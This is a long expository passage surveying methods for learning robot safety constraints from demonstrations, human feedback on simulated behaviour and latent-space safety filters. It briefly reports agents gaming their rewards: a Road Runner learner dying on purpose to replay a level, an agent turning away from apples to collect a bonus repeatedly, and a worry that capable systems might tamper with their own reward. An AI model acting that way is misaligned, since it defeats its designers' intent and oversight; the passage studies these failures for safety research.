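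If this happens on a real robot, the arm hits the post during the first round. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) criticise earlier methods for this reason. They add that the main method that avoids live exploration still needs recordings from policies that may have broken the constraint.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, CF-KKT, fits a dynamics model to the expert's runs and uses it to generate similar runs with a higher reward. Since the expert passed up that reward, the method treats the generated runs as examples of violations. The network learns from them and from an approximate version of the KKT conditions. Zhang and colleagues report that in simulation CF-KKT recovered constraints better than earlier offline methods and led to safer behaviour.

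This removes the need for real accidents, but it relies on the expert having found a route that no small change would improve. The person who steered the arm half a metre from the post had not found one, because a slightly tighter arc would have been quicker and still safe. The program would treat that arc as a violation. The learned constraint could then keep the arm close to the demonstrated path, with no more freedom to improve than Ainsworth's emergency stop gives.

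Papadopoulos and Vouros do not try to recover the constraint at all. They object to a common way of scoring a run, which multiplies together the probabilities that each of its steps is safe. A run of 100 steps that are each 99 per cent likely to be safe scores only 0.37, and one unfamiliar step can bring the score close to zero, so the learner becomes too cautious. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, judges each state separately. A network estimates the probability $p(x)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations, and the learner's reward is roughly

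$$p(x)\,r(x,u)+(1-p(x))\log p(x).$$

The task reward counts most in familiar states and the negative second term in unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL also discourages the learner from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above a comparable demonstrated action. The learner can therefore leave the demonstrated states but has an incentive to return to them.

People using a keyboard recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. Each algorithm was trained three times and tested on 40 runs after each training. The table compares SafeQIL with VICRL, an earlier method that infers a constraint, and with soft actor-critic, which does not account for safety. The cost measures violations, and it was zero for the demonstrators on every task.

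| Task | SafeQIL: reward, cost | VICRL: reward, cost | Soft actor-critic: reward, cost | Demonstrators: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 5.3, 34.2 | 21.9, 63.0 | 27.5, 49.2 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1, 29.3 | 26.3, 5.5 | 58.8, 392.2 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | −3.8, 70.1 | −14.1, 34.7 | 19.5, 299.3 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | −0.6, 57.2 | −9.1, 55.8 | 1.5, 245.4 | 7.5 |

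SafeQIL's cost was 30 to 92 per cent lower than soft actor-critic's. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three tasks, though on two of them it earned much less reward. Both did much worse than the people they learned from, who never broke a constraint and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. On the button task, SafeQIL's cost also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 73. These figures come from tests after training, but SafeQIL learns by trial and error in the task itself, so it can also break constraints during training.

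### What it means that nobody went there

A state can be missing from the demonstrations because it is harmful, because it is useless, or because nobody happened to need it. If people always steer the arm to the left of the post, their recordings contain no states inside the post, to the right of it, or in the far corner of the bench. A program that uses only the states people visited cannot distinguish these cases.

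Treating the far corner as forbidden does no harm while the arm has no need to go there, but ruling out the right-hand side may exclude a shorter route. In other tasks this kind of mistake can be dangerous. Drivers hardly ever swerve onto the verge, so most recordings of ordinary driving do not show it, but swerving may be the only way to avoid a child in the road. The allowance $\xi$ in Ainsworth's method makes this worse, because the program removes the least visited states first. The bound limits the average loss of reward, and a manoeuvre needed once in a thousand runs has little effect on that average.

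Knowing the reward helps somewhat. If an efficient expert went around a state that would have saved time, the state is probably forbidden, but if going there would have gained nothing, its absence from the demonstrations isn't evidence either way. Demonstrations with different goals are therefore more informative than repetitions of one task. A person who fetches objects from all over the bench shows that the far corner is allowed, and if she still goes around the post every time, that is much stronger evidence that the post is forbidden. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses a method designed for several tasks that share a constraint.

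### Adding examples of what to avoid

Negative examples can settle some of these cases directly. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) calls a state and action positive if the agent can still recover afterwards, and negative if failure has become inevitable, even if the crash comes later. Anything it cannot classify is uncertain.

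A network learns a set of inequalities on the action from these examples, $g_i(x)\cdot u\le h_i(x)$, which depend on the current state. A positive example must satisfy all of them, and a negative one must break at least one. Before each move during learning, the program replaces the policy's proposed action with the closest one that satisfies the inequalities.

In a simple maze, a person steered the agent through 500 runs, which gave 7,228 positive examples. The program then tried other moves from the same positions and recorded those that would have hit an obstacle or the edge. These moves, with some additions, gave 15,994 negative examples. A learner with the resulting constraints earned higher rewards than one without them, both at the start and at the end.

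Pham and colleagues also reversed the person's moves and labelled the reversed moves negative. Going back the way one came is unhelpful in a maze but not dangerous, so the network again learned one label for both unsafe and unproductive moves. The inequalities also limit what the network can express. If the agent can pass an obstacle on either side, any set of linear inequalities that allows both diagonal moves also allows the move straight ahead between them. The network can therefore rule out hitting the obstacle only by also ruling out one of the safe sides.

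Where no person can supply examples, the CERES algorithm finds them by experiment. It puts a second policy into uncertain situations and trains it only to survive. The example is positive if this policy survives long enough and negative if it fails a set number of times. Finding negative examples therefore means crashing repeatedly from the same state, which is practical only in a simulator.

*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SECURE, a method meant to collect negative examples from ordinary users without anyone getting hurt. Users demonstrate *near-dangerous* states, which the robot would have to pass through before doing harm. With a coffee-serving robot, for example, a person holds an arm at a distance from the stationary robot that feels too close, and tilts the cup to an angle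 that seems risky.

SECURE trains a network $b(x)$ to be positive in safe states and negative in near-dangerous ones. It then uses the network as a *control barrier function*, which limits how quickly the robot may approach the boundary between them. With one common choice of limit, $b$ may fall by at most a tenth of its current value in each step, so the robot has to slow down as it gets closer. Checking an action against this limit requires a dynamics model to predict the action's effect.

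When a simulated arm had to push a tall block without toppling it, none of SECURE's runs were dangerous, compared with 31.3 per cent for inverse reinforcement learning, and its success rate was 96.6 per cent, compared with 52.9. In a second test, a real robot cut food next to a person. With the comparison methods, it touched the person's arm in all ten runs. With SECURE, it never did, and it finished the task nine times. The tests suggest that a few hundred examples of getting too close to danger can add a great deal to demonstrations of the task. But people had to choose which dangers to demonstrate, and Yang, Chen and colleagues accept that in driving even a near-dangerous demonstration could put people at risk.

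### When the demonstrator makes a mistake

All of these methods depend on the demonstrations being safe. If a demonstrator clips the post, an emergency stop built from the recordings may classify the collision as normal behaviour. Removing rarely visited states helps when mistakes are rare, but it also removes rare manoeuvres that were correct.

One bad demonstration does more damage in CoCoRL, because the hull stretches to include it and everything between it and the others. Suppose a third driver joins the two in the earlier example and speeds for 20 seconds, well over the true limit. His totals are $(20,0)$, and the program will now accept a policy that speeds for 10 seconds and follows too closely for 3. The safety proof no longer applies, and the program cannot detect the error because the demonstrations are its only information about the limit.

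Yang, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of labelling mistakes by swapping safe and unsafe labels in their simulated tasks, and report strong performance with up to half of the labels wrong. This result is hard to accept as stated, because they used equal numbers of safe and near-dangerous examples, and swapping a random half of the labels would remove all their information about danger. Either they added the errors in some other way, or the tests were not sensitive to label quality.

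Random errors partly cancel out in a large set of examples, so they are also easier to handle than a bad habit that everyone shares. If every recorded driver goes ten kilometres an hour over the limit, more recordings will only increase a program's confidence that this is allowed.

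## Having people judge imagined behaviour: ReQueST

People can often fill the gaps that demonstrations leave. A program that has only recordings cannot tell whether the far corner of the bench is dangerous, but a person who sees a picture of the arm there can tell immediately, often without being able to write the rule as code.

Human judgement could therefore replace a written safety function, provided people see the dangerous situations before anyone gets hurt. A person could watch the machine and stop each dangerous action. ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", instead shows people simulated behaviour and collects their verdicts before the machine acts.

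### Blocking actions as they happen

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person supervise a learner in three Atari games. At each step the learner proposed an action, and the person either allowed it or replaced it with a safe one. The learner also received a penalty for each blocked action. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions, the *Blocker*, took over permanently. The Blocker is a kind of safety classifier, but unlike LS3's, it needs no recorded violations, because it learns what is dangerous from actions the person stopped.

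The researchers had to invent an accident for each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. With no oversight, the learner had more than ten thousand accidents in each game. With blocking, it had none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

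An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed after 16 million frames, when the learner found a place to die in the top right corner of the screen that the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous. Dying at the right moment let the learner repeat the first level and collect more points. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

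They also tried giving the learner large penalties without blocking any actions. Accidents became rarer but never stopped. In Pong, this was because the network kept forgetting what it had learned. As training continued, the probability it gave to a forbidden action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. So the Blocker has to stay in place even after the learner seems to have learned the rule.

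The main obstacle is labour. If a person needs $t$ seconds per observation, one observation in $\rho$ shows an attempted accident, and the Blocker needs $N$ such examples, then the time required is

$$C=t\times\rho\times N.$$

For Pong this was $0.8\times 166\times 120$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The ratio $\rho$ was low because the untrained learner kept trying the forbidden move. Once the learner had been trained to avoid that move, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from the trained learner would take 110 days of watching round the clock. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take at least a year.

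The person also has to react in time. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down and chose only accidents that a player can avoid at the last moment. In the braking example, someone who waits until the gripper is 20 centimetres from the post intervenes too late.

ReQueST uses two of the remedies they suggested. It looks for catastrophes deliberately, so that $\rho$ stays low, and its learner has a model of its surroundings.

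### How ReQueST chooses what to show

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, which is designed for a setting where the program doesn't know the dynamics, the reward or which states are unsafe. A person knows the reward and which states are unsafe, but has limited time to answer questions.

The program first trains a generative model on recorded behaviour. The model gives a probability to any run $\tau$, made up of states $x_t$ and actions $u_t$:

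$$p(\tau)\propto p(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,u_t).$$

The first factor describes where runs begin, and the rest is a dynamics model. For images, this model predicts latent states, as LS3 does, but a decoder then turns them back into pictures for the person to view.

The program then constructs runs to ask about by solving

$$\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau).$$

$J$ measures how useful a verdict on the run would be, and the second term keeps the run realistic. With a small $\lambda$ the program may produce pictures that nobody can interpret, while a large $\lambda$ restricts it to ordinary behaviour. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$, each of which produces its own kind of query:

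| What the query maximises | What it is meant to find |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among several reward models | Cases in which an answer would change the predictions |
| Predicted reward | Behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good |
| Negative predicted reward | Unsafe states, which ordinary recordings seldom contain |
| Distance from the runs already labelled | Behaviour unlike anything the person has judged |

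The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. An ensemble of four neural networks learns to predict the label, and the program converts the predicted probabilities into a reward,

$$\hat r=p_{\text{good}}R_{\text{good}}+p_{\text{unsafe}}R_{\text{unsafe}}+p_{\text{neutral}}R_{\text{neutral}}.$$

ReQueST retrains the networks after each round of answers and constructs new queries until the person is satisfied. The queries also let the person check what the networks have learned. If the networks assign a high reward to an imagined run that shows the car in a ditch, the person can correct the mistake before any real car moves.

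Finally, a model predictive controller picks the action sequence with the highest predicted total of $\hat r$. Unlike SAVED and LS3, ReQueST has no separate limit on violations and no safe set, so an unsafe state only lowers a plan's score. People judge which states are unsafe, but the designer chooses the size of the penalty. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues set the three rewards to 1, −10 and 0. A state with an 80 per cent chance of being good and a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe then scores $0.8-2=-1.2$, so the controller avoids it. For a car-racing game they chose 10, −1 and 0, so that the car would not drive too cautiously. The same probabilities then give $8-0.2=7.8$, so the controller seeks the state out.

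### A trap that the learner never visited

The navigation task takes place on a square, with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. During training the agent starts in the lower left corner, where it has little reason to go near the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right corner and has to get round the trap to reach the goal.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that had people judge only states the agent had actually visited. In one, the agent followed the current reward model, and in the other it moved at random. Neither method learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time in the test. ReQueST's reward model classified all the unsafe states correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

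The queries also exposed a mistake in the reward model. The initial demonstrations went up and to the right to reach the goal, so the model at first gave high rewards to everything further in that direction. The first reward-maximising queries therefore showed the far corner, and labelling them neutral corrected the error.

This experiment demonstrates the idea clearly, but under very favourable conditions. A program with the correct answers stood in for the person, and the researchers wrote the dynamics model by hand. They also set $\lambda$ to zero and made each query a single jump from the start to any position. ReQueST could therefore ask about every point in the square, including points that no real move could reach in one step. The reward model learned about the trap even from positions picked at random, though more slowly. ReQueST's advantage also depended on moving the agent's starting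 position between training and testing. When the starting position stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the other learners, and in some cases did worse.

The car-racing game was a harder test, because the program had to learn the game's dynamics from images. ReQueST earned more reward there too, even with the same starting conditions in training and testing. Removing the queries that minimise predicted reward hurt performance most, since the recordings seldom showed the car off the road. But Reddy and colleagues had trained the generative model on random driving, which can include accidents. They argue that the model can be reused for many later tasks without repeating those accidents, and suggest training it on safe demonstrations as an alternative.

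### Apples, a cliff edge and real people

Rahtz and colleagues tried that alternative in a first-person, three-dimensional game, with paid contractors instead of simulated users. The agent had to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. A run lasted at most 900 steps, or about 15 seconds.

In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the danger was a pair of red blocks, and touching either one counted as unsafe. The distance between the blocks determined the reward that an ordinary learner received, so an agent could give itself a high score by pushing them apart. Each version came in three sizes, and a larger arena left more room between the apples and the danger.

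Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each and produced about 15,000 runs in total. Rahtz and colleagues told them to look at everything from many angles and to stay away from the danger. Training the dynamics model on these recordings to predict future images took about two weeks on eight graphics processors for each of the six arenas.

The contractors gave their judgements by drawing *reward sketches*. A contractor watched a predicted clip of 50 frames and drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the lowest value as soon as the agent came too close to the edge or a block. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The next 200 came from optimising for high or low predicted reward, so Rahtz and colleagues used only two of the four kinds of query. They report that all the sketches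 took 10 person-hours. At their figure of about 90 seconds per sketch, 700 sketches would take 17.5 hours, but both totals are much smaller than the 160 hours of exploration.

In the cliff-edge task, ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than R2D2, an ordinary reinforcement learner. R2D2 learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times first. The ReQueST agent ate about two. An agent that moved at random ate about one and fell off in half of its runs.

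With the red blocks, R2D2 hardly learned the task. Once it had pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, its reward stayed high until the end of the run, and eating an apple made no difference to its score. Only ReQueST could do the task, probably because its rewards came from people's judgements of pictures and not from the blocks. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

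Replacing the sketches with the three labels from the original ReQueST made performance much worse. The agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten.

### Whose accidents count

All of ReQueST's unsafe events during training were mistakes by the contractors, who sometimes fell off the edge or bumped into a block while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues did not try very hard to prevent these mistakes, and they expect that more careful contractors would bring the number close to zero. The factor of 3 to 20 therefore depends as much on how careful the contractors were as on the algorithm.

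The count also leaves out the runs that Rahtz and colleagues used to choose their settings. They could not tell from the sketches alone which reward models would work well, so they ran agents in the game that stood in for the real world. They acknowledge that nobody could do this with a real machine. Ideally they would have tested the agent inside the learned simulator, but its predictions were not accurate enough over a whole run.

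The contractors made mistakes, so the dynamics model had been trained on some real falls. Rahtz and colleagues deleted every run that contained an unsafe state, retrained the model and collected new sketches of the clips it produced. The resulting agent was about as safe as the first one, both at the cliff edge and with the blocks.

So the learner did not need recordings of accidents, but this does not mean it could predict an accident it had never seen. The contractors had deliberately walked near the edges, and those runs stayed in the data. They also gave the lowest mark to being close to the edge, so the agent could learn to avoid falling without learning what a fall looks like.

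### A hand-written rule returns

The sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, so the agent would have earned the most reward by walking up to one and standing there. The reward model processed one image at a time, so it could not detect that an apple had just disappeared. Rahtz and colleagues therefore wrote a rule by hand. If the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, the program counted an apple as eaten and added 100 to the reward.

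The agent sometimes earned the bonus without eating anything. It walked up to an apple and turned sharply away, so that the apple left its view and the predicted reward dropped. It could then turn back and repeat this. The method was meant to avoid badly specified rules, but the bonus was one, although it was part of how the method defined the task, not how it defined danger.

The bonus could also affect safety. A step beside the edge subtracts at most 1 from the planner's sum, so a plan that earns 100 can include dozens of such steps and still score above zero. Rahtz and colleagues do not report whether this caused any falls. A separate limit on violations, like the one in LS3, would have prevented the planner from offsetting these steps with reward.

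The controller was also slow and replanned infrequently. It compared 128 random action sequences and carried out the first 50 steps of the best one, less than a second of play, before planning again. With 50 machines working in parallel, a 15-second run took about 15 minutes.

### When a person cannot judge the picture

Rahtz and colleagues note that their results assume, among other things, that people can recognise unsafe states, or at least the states around them. This assumption fails when the camera does not show the danger. It could also fail with more capable systems, which might interfere with their own reward in ways that no one notices. Reddy and colleagues point out that in long tasks, such as running a public transport system or choosing a series of drug treatments, people may be unable to tell from a short stretch of behaviour whether the task is going well.

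ReQueST also depends on danger being visible before it is too late to avoid. Near the edge of a cliff, an agent can be still safe but plainly too close. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and a moment later it can't be saved, so a safe recording contains no half-dropped cup for people to mark as a warning.

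One suggestion is to train the dynamics model on plastic cups and hope that it generalises. This could teach the model how a cup falls, but it would still have to learn from somewhere else that porcelain breaks. The robot may instead keep to behaviour that people have marked as good and carry the cup with its gripper closed. That works only if nothing dangerous lies on the way to the goal, so it would not have worked with the red blocks, which were in the way.

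A dynamics model trained on safe runs may also predict nonsense where it has no data, so people judge something that would never happen. Contractors were told to give unclear clips a sketch of zero, the same mark as for a harmless view of a wall. This is sensible if the blur is random, but predictions tend to be worst in unfamiliar situations, and marking these as neutral gives the agent no reason to avoid them.

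The last requirement is people who can explore safely. Any contractor can walk around a virtual arena, but few people can fly a helicopter through aerobatics, and those few would have to record every unusual manoeuvre. Even exploring the arena was tedious. Some contractors stood idle for part of their runs, and some reported mild motion sickness in one round of feedback.

### What has followed

A later paper, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), also uses simulated behaviour, but has a person say which of two runs is better. It generates both runs with a learned dynamics model, without moving the robot.

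In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) returned to the car-racing game with real users. ReQueST needed over three minutes of computation to construct one 50-step clip. Their best ReQueST model used 75 clips, which meant about four hours of waiting on top of 102 minutes of labelling. Their own method, DROPJ, lets a person drive inside the learned simulator and crash there on purpose. Ten such drives took about five minutes and produced more varied clips. With the same kind of labels, the resulting car scored somewhat higher than ReQueST's, though the difference could be due to chance ($p=0.06$). It left the road about as often.

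DROPJ then asks whether each of two clips is safe, and asks for a preference only if both are. The reward model turns the difference $\Delta$ between the clips' total rewards into a probability that the first is better,

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

and training moves $P$ towards a target. If both clips are safe and the person prefers the first, the target is 0.75, which the model meets exactly when $\Delta=\ln 3\approx 1.1$. If only the second is unsafe, the target is 1, which no finite $\Delta$ reaches, so training keeps widening the gap. This gives safety priority over speed, but it does not guarantee that the car will stay on the road.

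In the tests the car left the road significantly less often than with plain preferences, and it drove more slowly. A second person answered the same 600 questions, and the two disagreed on only about 2 per cent of the answers that involved an unsafe clip, but both had skipped 172 questions, partly because the simulator had produced impossible pictures. The method failed when Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted more than 15 per cent of the answers that concerned danger.

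Kazantzidis and colleagues describe DROPJ as completely safe during training, because everything after the first recordings happens in the simulator. But those recordings were 600 runs in the original game, some of them deliberately unsafe, and the researchers recommend including past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier. This is less safe than Rahtz and colleagues' run, which had no accidents. All the tests so far took place in video games.

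*When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses errors in the learned simulator. It studies safety filters, which are programs that override dangerous actions. These filters learn inside a world model and can miss dangers that the model predicts badly. The paper's method uses the model's observed errors to adjust the filter while the robot is running. In its two simulated tests, with a car and a robot arm, the world models learned from recorded failures as well as successes.

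Human blocking has also developed. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), recent systems let a person take over a robot and then train the robot on the corrections, and one of them penalises the robot when a takeover starts, so the person's correction need not be good. In most of these systems, someone still has to watch, decide when to step in and steer. In *UniIntervene++*, a second learned program, trained alongside the robot's policy, decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control. A person can still take over if that program misses something, but only if they are watching at the time.

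## Can a safety classifier be trusted on camera images?

LS3 and ReQueST both use a neural network to recognise danger in images. How far people can trust such a network depends on which image features it has learned to associate with danger and on how it handles images unlike its training data.

### Why distance between pictures is a poor guide

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and somebody turns up a lamp, which raises every value by 0.02. The image has then moved a distance of

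$$0.02\times\sqrt{12{,}288}\approx 2.2.$$

Now suppose that the lamp stays as it was, but a few sweets spill onto the table and change a patch of 4 by 4 pixels by 0.3 in all three colours. That affects only 48 values, and the image moves

$$0.3\times\sqrt{48}\approx 2.1.$$

SAVED accepts any state within a distance $\alpha$ of a logged one. On these images, an $\alpha$ large enough to accept the brighter lamp would also accept the spill. Writing a rule by hand is no easier, because a spill can be any colour and appear anywhere on the table.

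Better measurements would not always help. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, consider a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They point out that even with the exact position of every object, it would be extremely hard to write a function for the failures, or a model of how the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table affect one another. But anyone who looks at the table can see whether sweets are lying on it. (Dangers that a camera cannot show, such as the temperature of a pan, are a separate problem.)

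### Finding failures before they are visible

Nakamura and colleagues' *latent safety filter* checks each action that a controller proposes and replaces the ones that would lead to an unavoidable failure. It uses a world model trained on recorded runs, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ that gives each latent state $z$ a positive score if it is safe and a negative one if it is a failure. The classifier learns from labelled images by minimising

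$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}}\max\big(0,\ \delta-\ell(z)\big)+\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}}\max\big(0,\ \delta+\ell(z)\big).$$

With $\delta=0.5$, for example, a safe image with a score of 0.7 adds nothing to the first sum, one with 0.2 adds 0.3, and one with −0.4 adds 0.9. Without $\delta$, the network could give every image a score of zero and incur no penalty. The formula averages the two groups separately, so a small number of failures counts as much as a large number of safe images.

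Like LS3's, this classifier recognises only failures that have already happened. Once the robot has jerked the closed end of the bag upwards, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, although the image still looks harmless. To find such states, Nakamura and colleagues use a *safety value*,

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. $V(z)$ is roughly the lowest score that the robot will encounter from now on if it acts as safely as it can.

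In the braking example, let the score be the gripper's distance from the post in metres, or −1 after a collision. The gripper needs 25 centimetres to stop, so from 40 centimetres away it can stop 15 centimetres from the post, and $V=0.15$. From 20 centimetres away every action ends in a collision, so $V=\min(0.2,-1)=-1$, even though the current score is positive.

This is the calculation that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does on a grid. A grid is out of the question here, because even in the simplest of their tests the latent state had 544 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues instead train a network to approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model, using a discounted version of the equation,

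$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes repeated updates settle on a single answer. In a driving test, each imagined run started from a recorded image and lasted only 25 steps, so that the predictions would not drift too far from the data. Because the filter learns from imagined runs, the robot has no further accidents during learning, although the recordings must include some accidents.

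Training also produces a fallback policy, which picks the action that leads to the highest $V$. At run time, the program predicts the state $z'$ that would follow the controller's proposed action. If $V(z')$ is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action. In theory the threshold could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in a simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on a real robot to leave room for error.

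Unlike LS3, a latent safety filter doesn't need successful runs or a goal, so the same filter can protect a robot under different controllers, including a person with a joystick.

### A car, three blocks and a bag of sweets

In the driving test, a simulated car moved at a constant one metre per second and could only steer left, steer right or go straight. It had to avoid a disc with a radius of half a metre. Since the car could not brake, a collision was unavoidable from some positions outside the disc. The world model learned from 2,000 random drives, and the program labelled each image from the car's true position.

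The car's true state consists of only three numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues could compute the correct answer on a grid and compare the safety value $V$ with it. $V$ had an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no errors. A version that received the car's true state instead of images scored 0.987. These scores measure how well $V$ separates recoverable from unrecoverable states, not how well the classifier recognises a collision in an image.

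The detailed figures separate dangerous mistakes from harmless ones, which an F1 score does not. About 22 per cent of all states were unsafe. The image version wrongly classified 1.4 per cent of these as safe, compared with 5 per cent for the version given the true state, but it also wrongly classified more safe states as unsafe. From 250 starting points where escape was possible, the image version's fallback policy avoided the disc 240 times and the other version's 246 times.

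Random driving had covered almost everything the car could do. Nakamura and colleagues then trained a world model on drives without right turns. The resulting filter treated states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This mistake made the filter too cautious, but later tests showed that gaps in the data can also make it too confident.

The second task required a simulated arm to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. The simulator again supplied the labels, counting a block as fallen if it was within one radian (about 57 degrees) of lying flat. In one 28-step recording, the classifier detected the failure only at the last step, when the blocks were down. The safety value had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to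 tip.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with SQRL, which uses the same world model and classifier but estimates risk with the formula from Recovery RL. Each version made 50 attempts:

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
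| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent safety filter reduced failures from 18 to 10 without making the robot stop attempting the task, whereas SQRL's performance depended heavily on the choice of limit. But even with the filter, the robot knocked over a block in one attempt out of five, even though a simulator had labelled every image correctly.

For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs on a real robot arm. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 a person lifted the bag without a spill, and in 150 a person spilled sweets in plain view of the cameras, possibly on purpose. People labelled the images. The world model used DINOv2, a vision network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of images. It turns each picture into 256 patches with 384 numbers each, so the latent state was long, at 98,304 numbers. These numbers are more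 useful than pixels because pictures with similar content tend to get similar numbers.

A person then controlled the arm with the filter on. When they tried to pull the bag up sharply by its closed end, the filter overrode them. It let them swing the bag from side to side, but more slowly, and did not interfere when they held the bag by its open end.

To measure the filter's effect, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad controller. It copied 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by the closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. With an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter it did so in 4 of 15, a fall of 63.6 per cent. Three of those four spills were a single sweet, and the other was 24 per cent of the bag. A good controller spilled one sweet in one run with the filter on and did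 the same with it off, so the filter didn't hinder it.

The results are encouraging for a danger that nobody could have written as a formula, but 15 runs per controller leave a lot of uncertainty about the true rates. The filter also learned from 150 recorded spills of the same sweets from the same kind of bag.

### A different brand of sweets

The recordings showed only red bags of Skittles on a wooden table. Nakamura and colleagues next replayed a recorded motion known to cause a spill. The filter still prevented the spill when the Skittles bag was green or purple, and when a black cloth covered the table.

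It failed with M&M's. Their bags are stiffer and more papery, and the sweets have different weights. With one of the bags, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 recognised the new bags as the same sort of object, but the dynamics model could not predict that they would move differently. If so, better image recognition would not have solved the problem. A classifier that correctly identifies spilled sweets is still of little use if the world model does not predict the spill.

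They acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the model's training data must include some unsafe behaviour. They also had no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the safety value can combine. A filter trained to prevent spills has to learn a new safety value before it can prevent anything else. They suggest giving the network a description of the constraint as an extra input, so that people could change the constraint without retraining.

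### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a driving example of the more dangerous kind of error. A world model had never been trained on images of a car inside a forbidden rectangle. When it predicted the result of driving into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside. A filter trained on such predictions would learn that driving into the rectangle is safe. The equation for $V$ makes this worse, because it assumes that the robot will take the best available action, and an action with an impossibly good predicted outcome looks best.

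Seo and colleagues check whether each *transition*, the step from one state to the next, resembles the training data. Checking only the predicted states would not have worked in this example, because the state after the jump looked completely ordinary. The combination of state and action that preceded it was unfamiliar.

As in SAVED, several networks predict the next state, here five for the robot tasks and ten for the car, and each network $\hat f_k$ returns a probability distribution. The program measures how much the $K$ distributions disagree by

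$$u=H\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat f_k\right)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(\hat f_k),$$

where $H$ is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a block could fall either way and all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If each network makes a confident but different prediction, the combined distribution is much wider than any single one, and $u$ is large. The formula therefore picks out uncertainty that comes from a lack of data and ignores randomness that more data would not remove.

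Any transition with $u$ above a threshold $\epsilon$ then counts as a failure. In place of $\ell(z)$, the equation for the safety value uses

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The filter now intervenes when a visible failure is about to become unavoidable, and also when the robot is about to enter a situation that the model cannot predict.

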